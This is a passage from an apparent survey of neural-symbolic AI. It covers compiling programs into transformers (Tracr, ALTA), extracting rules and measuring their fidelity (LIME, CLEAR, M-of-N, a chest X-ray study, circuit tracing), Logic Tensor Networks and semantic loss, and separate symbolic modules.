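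Suppose a program must compute, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It first marks every x with 1 and every other token with 0, which a feedforward layer can do. An operation called "select" then picks which positions to use for each output, in this case the current position and all earlier ones, and "aggregate" averages the marks at those positions. Together, select and aggregate make up one pass of attention. For the sequence x, a, c, x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

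RASP began as a way of thinking about what transformers can compute. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind built Tracr, a working compiler for it. Tracr works out which operations depend on which, assigns them to attention and feedforward layers in a suitable order, and writes the weights without any training. Its demonstration programs do small tasks, such as counting tokens, sorting a sequence and checking whether brackets match. The user must fix the vocabulary and maximum length in advance. Within those limits, the compiled network reproduces the program's behavior up to numerical error, which arises because attention only approximates exact selection and feedforward layers only approximate some numerical functions.

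Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test tools for interpreting networks, a different purpose from KBANN's. Because the workings of a compiled network are known in advance, researchers can check whether a tool gives the right answer. The compiler makes this easy by reserving separate places in the vector for each variable of the program. This is a localist representation, whereas transformers trained on data normally develop distributed ones, so a tool that succeeds on a compiled transformer may still fail on a trained one.

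Peter Shaw and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 with ALTA, a language and compiler that can also express loops by reusing the same layer. They used it to construct transformers that add numbers and determine whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of ones, with the same weights for every length. They also studied algorithms that a transformer can represent but ordinary training does not find. Compilation can build these algorithms into a transformer, while more training examples of the same kind may not produce them.

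## Reading logic out of a neural network and putting it back

Some extraction methods use only a trained network's inputs and outputs. They work for networks of any size but don't explain the network's internal reasoning. Other methods describe individual neurons from their weights, which can reveal the reasoning, but only if the neurons stand for something a person can name.

### Searching the inputs in order

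The surest way to describe a network is to try every possible combination of inputs. Twenty true-or-false inputs have about a million combinations, but 60 have more than a billion billion. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, reduce the number that must be tested by ordering the combinations, so that the network's output for one determines its output for several others.

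A neuron might have inputs A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1, and output 1 if the weighted sum is at least 4.5. All the weights are positive, so switching an input on can never switch the neuron off.

| Inputs that are on | Sum | Output | What else this settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 3 | 0 | B alone, C alone and no inputs also give 0 |
| A, C | 5 | 1 | All three inputs also give 1 |
| A, B | 6 | 1 | Nothing new |
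| A | 4 | 0 | Nothing new |

Four queries are enough to determine the output for all eight combinations, and they yield two rules, "output if A and B" and "output if A and C". If the weight of B were negative, the same search would work with "not B" in place of B.

Garcez and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete for what they call regular networks, where this kind of ordering holds throughout. Sound means every extracted rule is true of the network, and complete means the rules cover everything the network does. In other networks, an input may raise the output through one hidden neuron and lower it through another. The method then extracts rules from regular parts of the network and combines them so that the result is still sound.

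Ordering helps much less when many inputs matter about equally. If a neuron outputs 1 whenever at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on, each of the 184,756 possible sets of ten needs its own "if" rule. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb accept that soundness normally requires an exponential amount of computation, and say that in practice only a measure of fidelity may be available. Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger are more optimistic. They extract rules one neuron at a time, using a search tree to skip large parts of the search, and report good running times on average.

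Checking whether extracted rules are true of a network can be very slow in the worst case. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) considers rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one" and proves that checking them is co-NP-complete. This means that one counterexample can quickly refute a rule, but no known method can confirm every true rule without sometimes taking exponential time. The proof turns any logical formula into a network whose output can reach 1 if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula, so the rule "the output always stays below 1" is true exactly when the formula has no solution. Researchers had been extracting rules for thirty years, but Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify them.

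### Fidelity and accuracy

Another approach takes less computation because it skips the proof and queries the network as an oracle. In 1995, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik trained a decision tree on a network's answers instead of the correct labels. The network can label any input, so the program can generate more examples whenever a branch of the tree has too few. Each path from the top of the finished tree to a leaf is a propositional rule.

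Nothing guarantees that such a tree matches the network, so one has to measure how well it does. For extracted rules R, a network N and a set of test inputs x with correct labels t:

- Fidelity is the share of inputs for which R(x) = N(x).
- Accuracy is the share of inputs for which R(x) = t.

Suppose that a network sorts 100 X-rays into "ill" and "healthy" and gets 10 of them wrong. Three sets of rules might compare with it as follows:

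| What the rules do | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every answer of the network, including its mistakes | 90% | 100% |
| Give the correct answer every time | 100% | 90% |
| Make 10 mistakes, all on images the network gets right | 90% | 80% |

The rules in the second row would be the best diagnostic tool, but anyone using them to audit the network would miss all its mistakes. The rules in the third row describe the network worst, even though they are exactly as accurate as it is.

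d'Avila Garcez and Lamb complain that many recent explanation methods have stopped measuring fidelity, so that an explanation can look excellent and be wrong. Their main example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains a single prediction. It generates artificial inputs, asks the classifier to label them, and fits a simple model that gives more weight to inputs near the case in question. Formally, it chooses

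ξ(x) = argmin over g of [L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)]

where f is the classifier, g a candidate explanation, π_x the neighbourhood of x, L the mismatch between g and f in that neighbourhood, and Ω the complexity of g. The formula deliberately trades some fidelity for simplicity.

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, tested how much fidelity LIME loses. They argue that an explanation should tell people what would have changed the outcome. If a bank's system turns down Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have accepted him at $35,000 or more, the smallest salary change that flips the decision is $3,000. Querying the classifier with higher and higher salaries gives the true change, and solving the explanation's equation gives its estimate. In an example from a diabetes classifier, the true change in the rescaled glucose value was −0.557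 and the estimate was −0.512, an error of 0.045. They count an estimate as faithful if the error is below 0.25, and report the percentage of faithful estimates for LIME and for their own method, CLEAR.

| Data set | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, also fitted to the flip points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris (flower species) | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
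| Credit (card defaults) | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast (tumours) | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column favors CLEAR because CLEAR fits its equation to the same points used to score it there. In the middle column, which is the fairer comparison, CLEAR still leads by 27 to 54 points. High accuracy can be misleading. On Credit, LIME's equations put over 94% of the test cases in the correct class, but their probabilities were off by about 8 percentage points, which is enough to put the decision boundary in the wrong place.

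The test is arguably unfair to LIME, which was not designed to predict flip points. White and d'Avila Garcez reply that the test measures the right thing if a satisfactory explanation has to answer what-if questions, as the philosopher James Woodward and the researcher Tim Miller have argued. That seems reasonable for a rejected loan applicant, but less so for someone who only wants to know which features mattered most.

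A later paper, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), used a different measure and also found LIME's local fidelity inadequate, with larger and more variable errors than a revised version of LIME. But there is no standard measure of fidelity. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, lists region perturbation, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimation and infidelity as measures in use, so a fidelity of 80% in one paper may not be comparable with 80% in another.

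### Rules for individual neurons

Methods that look inside a network need a form of rule that suits neurons. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik, who built KBANN, used M-of-N rules. For example, "H if at least 2 of (X₁, X₂, not X₃)" replaces three ordinary rules. The neuron in the earlier example needs 184,756 ordinary rules but only one M-of-N rule, "at least 10 of 20".

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Their method first picks a cut-off for each neuron, so that "X₁ is true" means that the neuron's value is above the cut-off. It then sorts the inputs of the neuron it is describing by the size of their weights, and considers only rules that use the first N inputs on that list. For 128 inputs, this leaves about 8,000 candidate rules. The method chooses the one with the lowest value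 of

L(R) = E(R) + β · C(R)

where E is the share of cases in which the rule and the neuron disagree, C is the rule's complexity and β sets how much complexity matters. Complexity depends on how many conditions the rule would contain if one wrote it out with only "and" and "or". For one neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule was of the form 5-of-13, which comes to 6,435 conditions. A 3-of-4 rule has 12, and its error was about 70% higher.

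The final layer was usually easy to describe. With a mild penalty on complexity, the rules matched it 98.7% of the time for handwritten digits, 98.8% for clothing and 99.9% for faces. But in a digit network whose earlier layers had learned without labels, no rule of any complexity described the final layer accurately. The hidden layers were harder. Rules of medium complexity were wrong 6 to 7% of the time for the second layer of two networks trained on digits, and error rates were higher for the third layer in networks trained in the usual way. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many inputs in the hidden layers matter too little individually to be included in a rule but have a significant effect together. They conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic, but that it remains useful for some parts of it.

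These figures are also a best case, because the experiment gave each layer's rules the network's true values as inputs. Explaining a deep neuron in terms of the image would require stacking the rules, so each layer's mistakes would feed into the next. If each rule is wrong 6% of the time, independently of the others, a rule with 12 inputs from the layer below gets at least one wrong input about 52% of the time. An M-of-N rule can tolerate some wrong inputs, but that tolerance is unlikely to be enough across many layers.

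Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. In a preliminary experiment, Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the output layer of the digit network with rules and tried 1,000 images that they had altered to fool the network. The network got all of them wrong, while the rules got 376 right. Using rules this way may be a defence against such attacks, as they suggest. But because the rules disagreed with the network on at least those 376 images, their fidelity was at most 62.4%, whereas rules for the same layer matched the network almost perfectly on ordinary images.

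Restricted Boltzmann machines, whose encodings the previous section described, allow a more direct reading. *Deep Logic Networks* (2018), by Son Tran and Artur d'Avila Garcez, turns each hidden neuron into one rule with a confidence value. The method finds a single number c for the neuron and replaces each weight with c if the input is an unnegated condition in the rule, −c if it is a negated one, and 0 if the rule leaves it out. Suppose the weights from inputs A, B, C and D are 3.0, −2.6, 2.8 and 0.4.

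1. The average size of the four weights is 2.2.
2. The weight from D is less than half of this, so zero approximates it better than 2.2 does, and D drops out.
3. The average of the remaining three is 2.8, and all of them are more than half of that, so the procedure stops.

The result is "2.8: h if and only if A and not B and C". Extracting the rule is very fast because it requires no search or queries. However, the rule treats 3.0 and 2.6 as equal and ignores D, which causes little error here but would cause more in a neuron with hundreds of small weights.

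### Concepts, automata and programs

When no single neuron stands for anything recognisable, one can look for a concept in the pattern across a whole layer. To find stripes, for example, a researcher collects images with and without stripes, records how a layer responds to each, and fits a boundary between the two groups. The direction across the boundary is called a concept activation vector. Nudging the layer's values in that direction shows whether "stripes" makes the output "zebra" more likely. d'Avila Garcez points to a system that combines these vectors with Logic Tensor Networks. Users can check whether a logical statement about the concepts holds in the network and, if the result is not the one they want, train the network further with an added constraint. This method finds only the concepts that somebody thought to look for.

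Networks that read sequences are naturally translated into machines with states. Omlin and Giles (1996) trained recurrent networks, which update an internal vector after each symbol, to recognise strings that follow a simple grammar. They then grouped similar vectors into clusters and treated each cluster as one state of a finite automaton. For example, if a network has learned to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, its vectors might fall into two clusters. Each 1 would move the network to the other cluster, and each 0 would leave it where it is. The resulting two-state automaton gives the right answer for strings of any length, even if the network's vectors would drift on long strings.

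Transformers have no such internal vector, so researchers have instead tried to recover programs in RASP, the language that Tracr compiles into transformers. Before anyone had extracted a program, researchers conjectured that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. But a proof that transformers can run such programs does not establish that training produces them. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a method that automatically recovers compact RASP-like programs from trained transformers. The method finds simple programs inside transformers that generalise to longer inputs, which supports the idea behind the conjecture. The models were small and had learned formal problems for which a short program could be expected to exist, and nobody knows whether one exists for a task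 such as summarising an email.

An alternative is to train the network in a way that makes extraction easy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2023 method that restricts training to weights that correspond to a valid RASP program, so the program can be read off afterwards. The same paper converts transformers compiled by Tracr into versions whose weights resemble trained ones. These are a more realistic test for extraction tools, and researchers still know which program each one implements.

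### One turn of the cycle: chest X-rays

Few studies have completed the neural-symbolic cycle of extracting logic from a network, reasoning with it and putting it back. Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2024) did so in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks*, which builds on a 2023 version, *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. They used 400 images for training and another 80 for validation, with equal numbers of healthy and ill patients.

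The study extracted logic from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 kernels. Each kernel is a filter that outputs a map of where a certain pattern occurs in the image. The study added up each kernel's response across the image and called the kernel "true" if the total was above its average over the training set. This gave 512 true-or-false statements per image, and a decision tree learned to predict the network's answer using only five of them.

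To find out what the five kernels responded to, the researchers trained another network to locate nine regions of the chest. One kernel matched the outline of the heart, and its response rose as that region became more uniform in texture. Doctors know this as the silhouette sign, in which fluid blurs the heart's edge. Another matched the upper part of the central chest. Two matched the collarbone, which should have nothing to do with pleural effusion, and the last matched no particular region. A doctor removed these three and added two kernels for the areas where the airways and blood vessels enter the left and right lungs. The new tree contained rules such as

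¬ET ∧ QT ∧ ¬AE → Effusion

where ET stands for the upper central chest, QT for the left lung's entry area and AE for the right's.

The last step was to train smaller "student" networks with only four kernels in an added final convolutional layer. One student learned only to reproduce its teacher's answers, while another also learned to make its four kernels respond like the four the doctor had approved.

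| Stage | Training accuracy | Fidelity | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.2% | – | 92.5% |
| Extracted tree | 94.5% | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| Tree after the doctor's changes | 94.8% | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| Student, answers only | 94.0% | 99.3% | 87.5% |
| Student, answers and kernels | 94.0% | 99.3% | 92.5% |

Fidelity for the trees measures agreement with the original network, but for the students it probably measures agreement with the doctor's tree. A student that agreed with the original network on 99.3% of the training images could not be 2.2 points less accurate than that network on the same images.

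Validation accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8% after the doctor's changes. Ngan and colleagues emphasise this rise, but it amounts to one more X-ray classified correctly out of 80. Teaching the student the approved kernels raised the number classified correctly by four, which is more encouraging but still weak evidence. The study does establish that the doctor could remove three of the five kernels with almost no loss of accuracy or fidelity, and that the student could work with 14.7 million adjustable parameters instead of 33.6 million.

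The study also concludes that a network can be accurate for the wrong reasons, and that extraction can reveal this when accuracy alone would not. This is plausible, but the table gives reason for caution. The trees with and without the collarbone kernels both describe the network well, and their fidelity differs by only about five training images out of 400. With 512 kernels, many of which respond to the same illness, there may be many equally faithful trees, so the collarbone's appearance in one of them is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

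The logic also added little accuracy. In the 2023 version, the kernel for the upper central chest classified 91.8% of the training images correctly by itself, only three percentage points behind the doctor's four-kernel tree. A student that learned from this one kernel scored 92.5% on the validation images, the same as the original network. The doctor did the reasoning between extraction and retraining, without a theorem prover or other formal method.

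To see what the cycle had preserved, Ngan and colleagues extracted rules again from the student that had learned the kernels. These rules differed from the doctor's and relied mainly on two of the four kernels, those for the heart and the upper central chest. The training objective did not require the student to keep the tree's structure. The cycle therefore taught the network which parts of the image to look at, but not the rules themselves.

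A further experiment mixed kernels from two networks trained on different sets of 400 images. Swapping the heart kernel for one from the second network gave a validation accuracy of 93.8%, and adding that network's windpipe kernel gave 90.0%. Being able to combine parts from different networks is useful because d'Avila Garcez hopes the cycle will let people share and reuse knowledge across tasks. Neither version of the study tested the students on X-rays from other hospitals, where medically sensible features would probably help most.

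### From small rule sets to language models

Ngan and colleagues' tree was small enough for a doctor to edit, but larger networks may need thousands of rules. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb concede that a large knowledge base may be no more explainable as a whole than a large network. They argue that individual outcomes are still easier to explain, because the knowledge base can supply a proof that lists the rules behind each one, perhaps six out of ten thousand. This is a good reply only if the symbols in those six rules mean something to the reader. Extraction from a hidden layer produces statements like "neuron 96 is above 0.0004", which tell the reader little.

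D'Avila Garcez doubts that extraction is feasible for language models. He is somewhat more hopeful about networks that learn from both text and images, because one can help explain the other.

Circuit tracing is the most ambitious attempt so far to do what he doubts can be done. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace a language model's feedforward layers with a trained substitute made up of "features". Only a few features are active at any time, and people can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. For a given prompt, the method then draws a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

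In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a substitute with 30 million features. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The path through Texas resembles a two-step derivation from "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines this reasoning with a recalled association.

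The translation is only approximate. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feedforward layers of an 18-layer research model with the substitute, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 98.2% for the X-ray tree, because random guessing would match a classifier with two equally common answers half the time, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Still, a description that picks a different next token from the model about half the time is far from a replacement for it.

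The graphs avoid this problem by adding a correction for everything the substitute gets wrong on the prompt in question, and by copying the original model's attention patterns. These steps guarantee that the graphs reproduce the model's output exactly, so the match is little evidence that the explanation is right. Interventions such as the swap from Texas to California are better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

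A graph is also less general than a rule, because it covers only one prompt. Researchers need further graphs and interventions to find out whether the model handles Ohio in the same way as Texas, whereas a logic program would cover every state with one rule containing variables. The method does not complete the neural-symbolic cycle either, because replacing a feature changes one run of the model but not its weights.

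## Using logic as a training objective

KBANN and similar systems write rules into a network's weights, where later training can erase them. Logic Tensor Networks put the rules into the loss function instead, which d'Avila Garcez and Odense call soft encoding. They argue that training can't erase this knowledge in the same way, because the network acquires it through training. They also argue that soft encoding allows a reasonable compromise when rules and data conflict.

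This approach also makes it easier to use rules with variables. With one neuron per statement, every new image would need a new neuron for "this image shows a cat". A network that takes an image as input can use the same output neuron for every image to represent how true it is that the image shows a cat.

A rule in the loss function is a soft constraint. Violating it increases the loss but remains possible, whereas a hard constraint rules out violations.

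### Truth values between 0 and 1

The loss has to change smoothly with the weights, so Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. For example, "it's hot" becomes gradually less true as the temperature drops. Probabilistic logic also uses numbers from 0 to 1, but in it "it's hot" is either true or false, and the number is the probability that it's true.

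*Logic Tensor Networks* (2016) introduced the method. A longer 2020 paper of the same name, by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, describes the full version, which translates each part of first-order logic into numbers or differentiable functions. In the table, a and b are the truth values of A and B.

| Part of the logic | Translation |
|---|---|
| Constant, such as one image | A vector or larger array of numbers |
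| Variable | A list of such arrays, such as a batch of images |
| Predicate, such as Cat(x) | A network with an output between 0 and 1 |
| not A | 1 − a |
| A and B | ab |
| A or B | a + b − ab |
| if A then B | 1 − a + ab |
| for all x | 1 − (average of (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p), where aᵢ is the truth value for object i |
| there exists x | (average of aᵢᵖ)^(1/p) |

If a network outputs cat = 0.9 and mammal = 0.4 for an object, the rule "every cat is a mammal" has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 for that object. For a second object with cat = 0.1 and mammal = 0.9, the truth value is 0.99. If p = 1, "for all" is the average of the two, about 0.73. If p = 2, it drops to 0.62, and as p increases further it approaches the lower value, 0.46. A higher p therefore makes the rule stricter. Badreddine and colleagues mostly train with p = 2, because a network that concentrates on outliers tends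 to get stuck, but they use p = 5 when they query the trained network.

The loss is 1 minus the combined truth value of all the formulas, which include labels, such as "image 1 shows a cat", as well as general rules.

Fuzzy truth makes it possible to use rules that have exceptions. *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (2017) treats "every cat has a tail" as a statement about what is normal, so a cat without a tail does not refute it. But training can also alter facts to fit a rule. Badreddine and colleagues trained a network on 14 people, with the rule that smoking causes cancer and data in which two smokers did not have it. The trained network slightly altered the facts about those two people. This is sensible if the data are noisy, but not if the rule is too strong.

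### Obeying a rule by denying its condition

Training would correct the first object using the derivatives of 1 − a + ab, which are a = 0.9 with respect to "mammal" and −(1 − b) = −0.6 with respect to "cat". Raising "mammal" by 0.1 makes the rule truer by 0.09, and lowering "cat" by 0.1 makes it truer by 0.06, so gradient descent raises "mammal" and lowers "cat". If it could move the two values directly, in small steps, "cat" would drop to about 0.67 by the time "mammal" reached 1. Starting from cat = 0.5 and mammal = 0.2, "cat" would reach 0 first, with "mammal" at only 0.38. The rule would then be completely true of an object that the network no longer classifies as a cat. Labeling the object as a cat would counteract this, but people often add rules because labels are scarce.

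Lowering "cat" is logically sound, since something that is not a mammal cannot be a cat. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, argue that it is often the better correction. Their example is "all ravens are black". If a network reports a raven that is not black, it may have misjudged the colour, mistaken something else for a raven, or found a real exception. Non-black things that are not ravens far outnumber ravens, so the second explanation is the most likely. The formula cannot account for these relative numbers because it uses only the two truth values.

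The same imbalance distorts training. If the network correctly gives an object values near 0 for both "raven" and "black", the rule is already true of it, but the derivative with respect to "raven" is still about −1. When most objects are like this, most of the gradient goes into lowering "raven" values that are already correct. Van Krieken and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to combine the rule's truth values across objects with a formula such as "for all" with p = 2, which makes the gradient vanish where the rule is already true. The other is a new family of "sigmoidal" implications, whose gradients are small in those cases. Badreddine and colleagues instead apply a rule only to objects that meet a condition, so the others get no gradient. This works only if a symbolic test can decide the condition as simply true or false.

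Some standard fuzzy operators are much worse for learning. If "for all" is the minimum, only the object with the lowest truth value receives a gradient, and that object may be a real exception, such as a raven painted red. Another standard choice, the Łukasiewicz operator, gives a gradient for only one in n! of the possible inputs, where n is the number of objects, or one in 3.6 million for ten objects. In van Krieken and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the largest improvements came from combinations of operators that do not satisfy the usual laws of logic, so the designer has to choose between preserving the logic and training well.

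### Learning digits from their sums

Badreddine and colleagues' clearest test of Logic Tensor Networks used pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum. If the sum is 3, the formula requires the two images to show digits that add up to 3. The pairs that satisfy it are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and training raises the network's values for these combinations. The comparison network had to choose one of the 19 possible sums without any information about addition. A harder version used two-digit numbers, with 199 possible sums.

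| Task | Training examples | Ordinary network | Logic Tensor Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 95.95% | 98.04% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 70.59% | 93.49% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 47.19% | 95.37% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 2.07% | 88.21% |

These figures are averages over the best 10 of 15 runs for each method. Badreddine and colleagues left out the worst runs because the Logic Tensor Network got stuck at the start in about one run in five, so its typical accuracy is lower than these averages. The results also depend on how one translates "there exists". Two-digit training went badly with p = 2 from the beginning, because the gradient favoured whichever digits happened to have the highest values in the untrained network. Raising p gradually from 1 to 6 worked best.

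The advantage is still very large, but the task suits the method unusually well because the rule is exactly right and supplies the part of the problem that is hardest for the ordinary network. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested Scallop, a related system that keeps its logic program after training. They found that it typically saved data only when the task had known logical operations and some answers were much rarer than others. Adding digits meets both conditions, since addition is a known operation and ten pairs of digits add up to 9 but only one adds up to 0.

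Researchers have since applied Logic Tensor Networks to less tidy problems. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses them to predict the outcomes of business processes such as loan applications. Its method trains the network in two stages and prunes the rules.

### The probability that a constraint holds

Another drawback of fuzzy truth values is that they depend on how one writes the formula. Suppose a network outputs 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, and exactly one of them should be true. "(A or B) and not (A and B)" has the truth value 0.86 × 0.76 = 0.65. "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" means the same thing, but its truth value is 0.56 + 0.06 − 0.56 × 0.06 = 0.59.

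Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid this by treating the outputs as probabilities. Their semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the constraint holds:

L(α, p) = −log Σ [Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ)]

The sum runs over the truth assignments that satisfy the constraint α. For each assignment, the first product covers the statements that are true in it and the second covers those that are false.

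In the example, two assignments satisfy the constraint. The probability that only A is true is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the probability that only B is true is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The total is 0.62, which is the same for any logically equivalent formula, and the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. Raising the probability of A by 0.1 would increase the total by 0.04, and lowering the probability of B by 0.1 would increase it by 0.06. Training therefore pushes the network towards "A and not B" without needing a label.

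Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, this is the only loss that satisfies a list of axioms. One axiom is that a stricter constraint never has a lower loss. Another is that requiring a single statement to be true has the same effect as an ordinary label. The calculation treats the network's outputs as independent of one another. Summing over all the satisfying assignments can also take a lot of computation when the constraint is complicated.

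Semantic loss has the same problem as the fuzzy version, because the network can still reduce the loss by lowering its probability for "cat". The rule "every cat is a mammal" fails for an object only if it is a cat and not a mammal, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.46, the same value as in the fuzzy version.

In their main test, Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The constraint was that each image shows exactly one of the ten digits. Accuracy rose from 78.46% without semantic loss to 98.38% with it. Two fuzzy versions of the constraint were useless, because their truth values were always 1 or within 0.01 of it.

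It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the logic. A simpler method, which only rewards the network for confident answers, achieved about nine-tenths of the gain without any formula, reaching 96.27%. Ladder networks, a specialised method for learning from unlabelled data, reached 98.94%, slightly better than semantic loss. When every image had a label, semantic loss made almost no difference. The stronger argument for semantic loss is that it also works for complicated constraints. Xu and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to extend the confidence method to these.

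### Why the same method counts as a hybrid and as an encoding

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb called Logic Tensor Networks hybrids because the logical reasoning happens outside the network. During training, the network passes truth values to the formulas, and the formulas determine the gradient that comes back.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense class the same method as an encoding because their definition is about what the network's outputs mean, and not about where the reasoning happens. They first work out which interpretation the network represents, meaning which objects count as cats, which count as mammals and so on. The network is a "neural model" of a set of rules if all the rules are true in every interpretation it represents. It doesn't matter whether somebody chose the weights by hand or gradient descent found them. On this definition, the cat network encodes its rule if it never labels something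 a cat without also labelling it a mammal, even though it performs no derivation.

The two classifications are compatible, but the second is very broad. D'Avila Garcez and Odense say that ordinary deep learning can count as soft encoding, because one can write the training labels as logical statements. The label "soft encoding" is therefore weak evidence about whether a system contains a symbolic module. They also concede that the trained network often satisfies the rules only approximately.

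A small example from Badreddine and colleagues shows why the trained network is a poor substitute for a theorem prover. They asked whether A follows from "A or B", which it does not, since B alone could be true. They trained ten times to make "A or B" true, and every run ended with both A and B true, which wrongly suggests that A follows. They then changed the objective to search for a counterexample, and training found one in which A was false and B true. This method is better, but gradient descent can miss a counterexample that exists, so a failed search does not prove that A follows.

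### What a penalty cannot guarantee

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how far a penalty can fall short. They trained a simple network to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections removed. The network predicted whether each connection belonged to the path, and semantic loss penalised any answer that was not a valid path.

| Share of test results | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
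|---|---|---|
| Individual connections correct | 85.91% | 83.14% |
| Whole path correct | 5.62% | 28.51% |
| Output is a valid path | 6.99% | 69.89% |

The penalty made valid paths ten times as common, but 30% of the outputs still broke the constraint. Lowering the penalty on training examples does not guarantee that the model will satisfy the constraint on new ones. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) notes that loss penalties in general encourage compliance but do not enforce it. It adds that once knowledge is built into the training objective, users can no longer inspect the symbolic reasoning behind an answer, whereas they could if the system kept its rules in a separate component.

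One reply is to build the constraint into the output layer. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that many networks already do this with softmax, a final layer that turns the scores for several categories into positive numbers adding up to 1. If the system then picks the highest, it always chooses one category. For "every cat is a mammal", a final step could replace the mammal score with the larger of the cat and mammal scores, so that 0.9 for cat and 0.4 for mammal become 0.9 for both. The system would then never label something a cat without also labelling it a mammal, whatever cut-off is used for both scores.

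Penalties can still be useful when a hard constraint is available. As Xu and colleagues note, softmax enforces the constraint used in their digit experiment, but it does not by itself help the network learn from unlabelled images. Semantic loss does help, because it trains the network to assign high probability to a single class. A system can use both, with a penalty during training and a hard constraint on the output.

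Constraints too complicated for a simple output layer can go into a separate program that checks, repairs or rejects each output. Marra and colleagues describe "shields" that do this for an AI agent's actions, including during training, when trial and error could be dangerous. The program has to run every time the system acts, and a strict guarantee may need far more computation than the approximate signal that suffices for training. The guarantee also covers only the formal specification and depends on the network perceiving its surroundings correctly. A shield that forbids a car to cross a red light does not help if the network misclassifies the red light as green.

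## Separate modules that exchange predicted symbols

A shield only checks what a network proposes. In other hybrid systems, the network recognises what is in the input and the symbolic program works out the answer. This design is Option 2 in d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's 2020 paper.

### The case for keeping the modules apart

The main argument for separate modules is that each can do what it does best. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from examples, but there is little reason to make it learn addition, since any computer can already add. The same goes for harder reasoning, since Marra and colleagues note that solvers for logical formulas can handle problems with millions of variables.

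*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this division of labour on pairs of handwritten numbers labelled only with their sum. In one version, a network read the digits and a logic program added them. In another, the network predicted the sum directly, and the rules of addition only contributed a penalty to its loss. A third version had no rules. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs.

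| Digits in each number | Separate program adds | Rules only in the loss | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 95.6% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 0.04% | 0% |

With a separate program, accuracy falls only because longer numbers contain more digits to misread. The other two networks have to learn which of 19,999 possible sums goes with each pair of four-digit numbers. Derkinderen and colleagues present these experiments mainly as a demonstration of their software and did not tune the penalty's weight, so tuning it might improve accuracy somewhat. Badreddine and colleagues' Logic Tensor Network did better on two-digit sums, but its network only had to read the digits.

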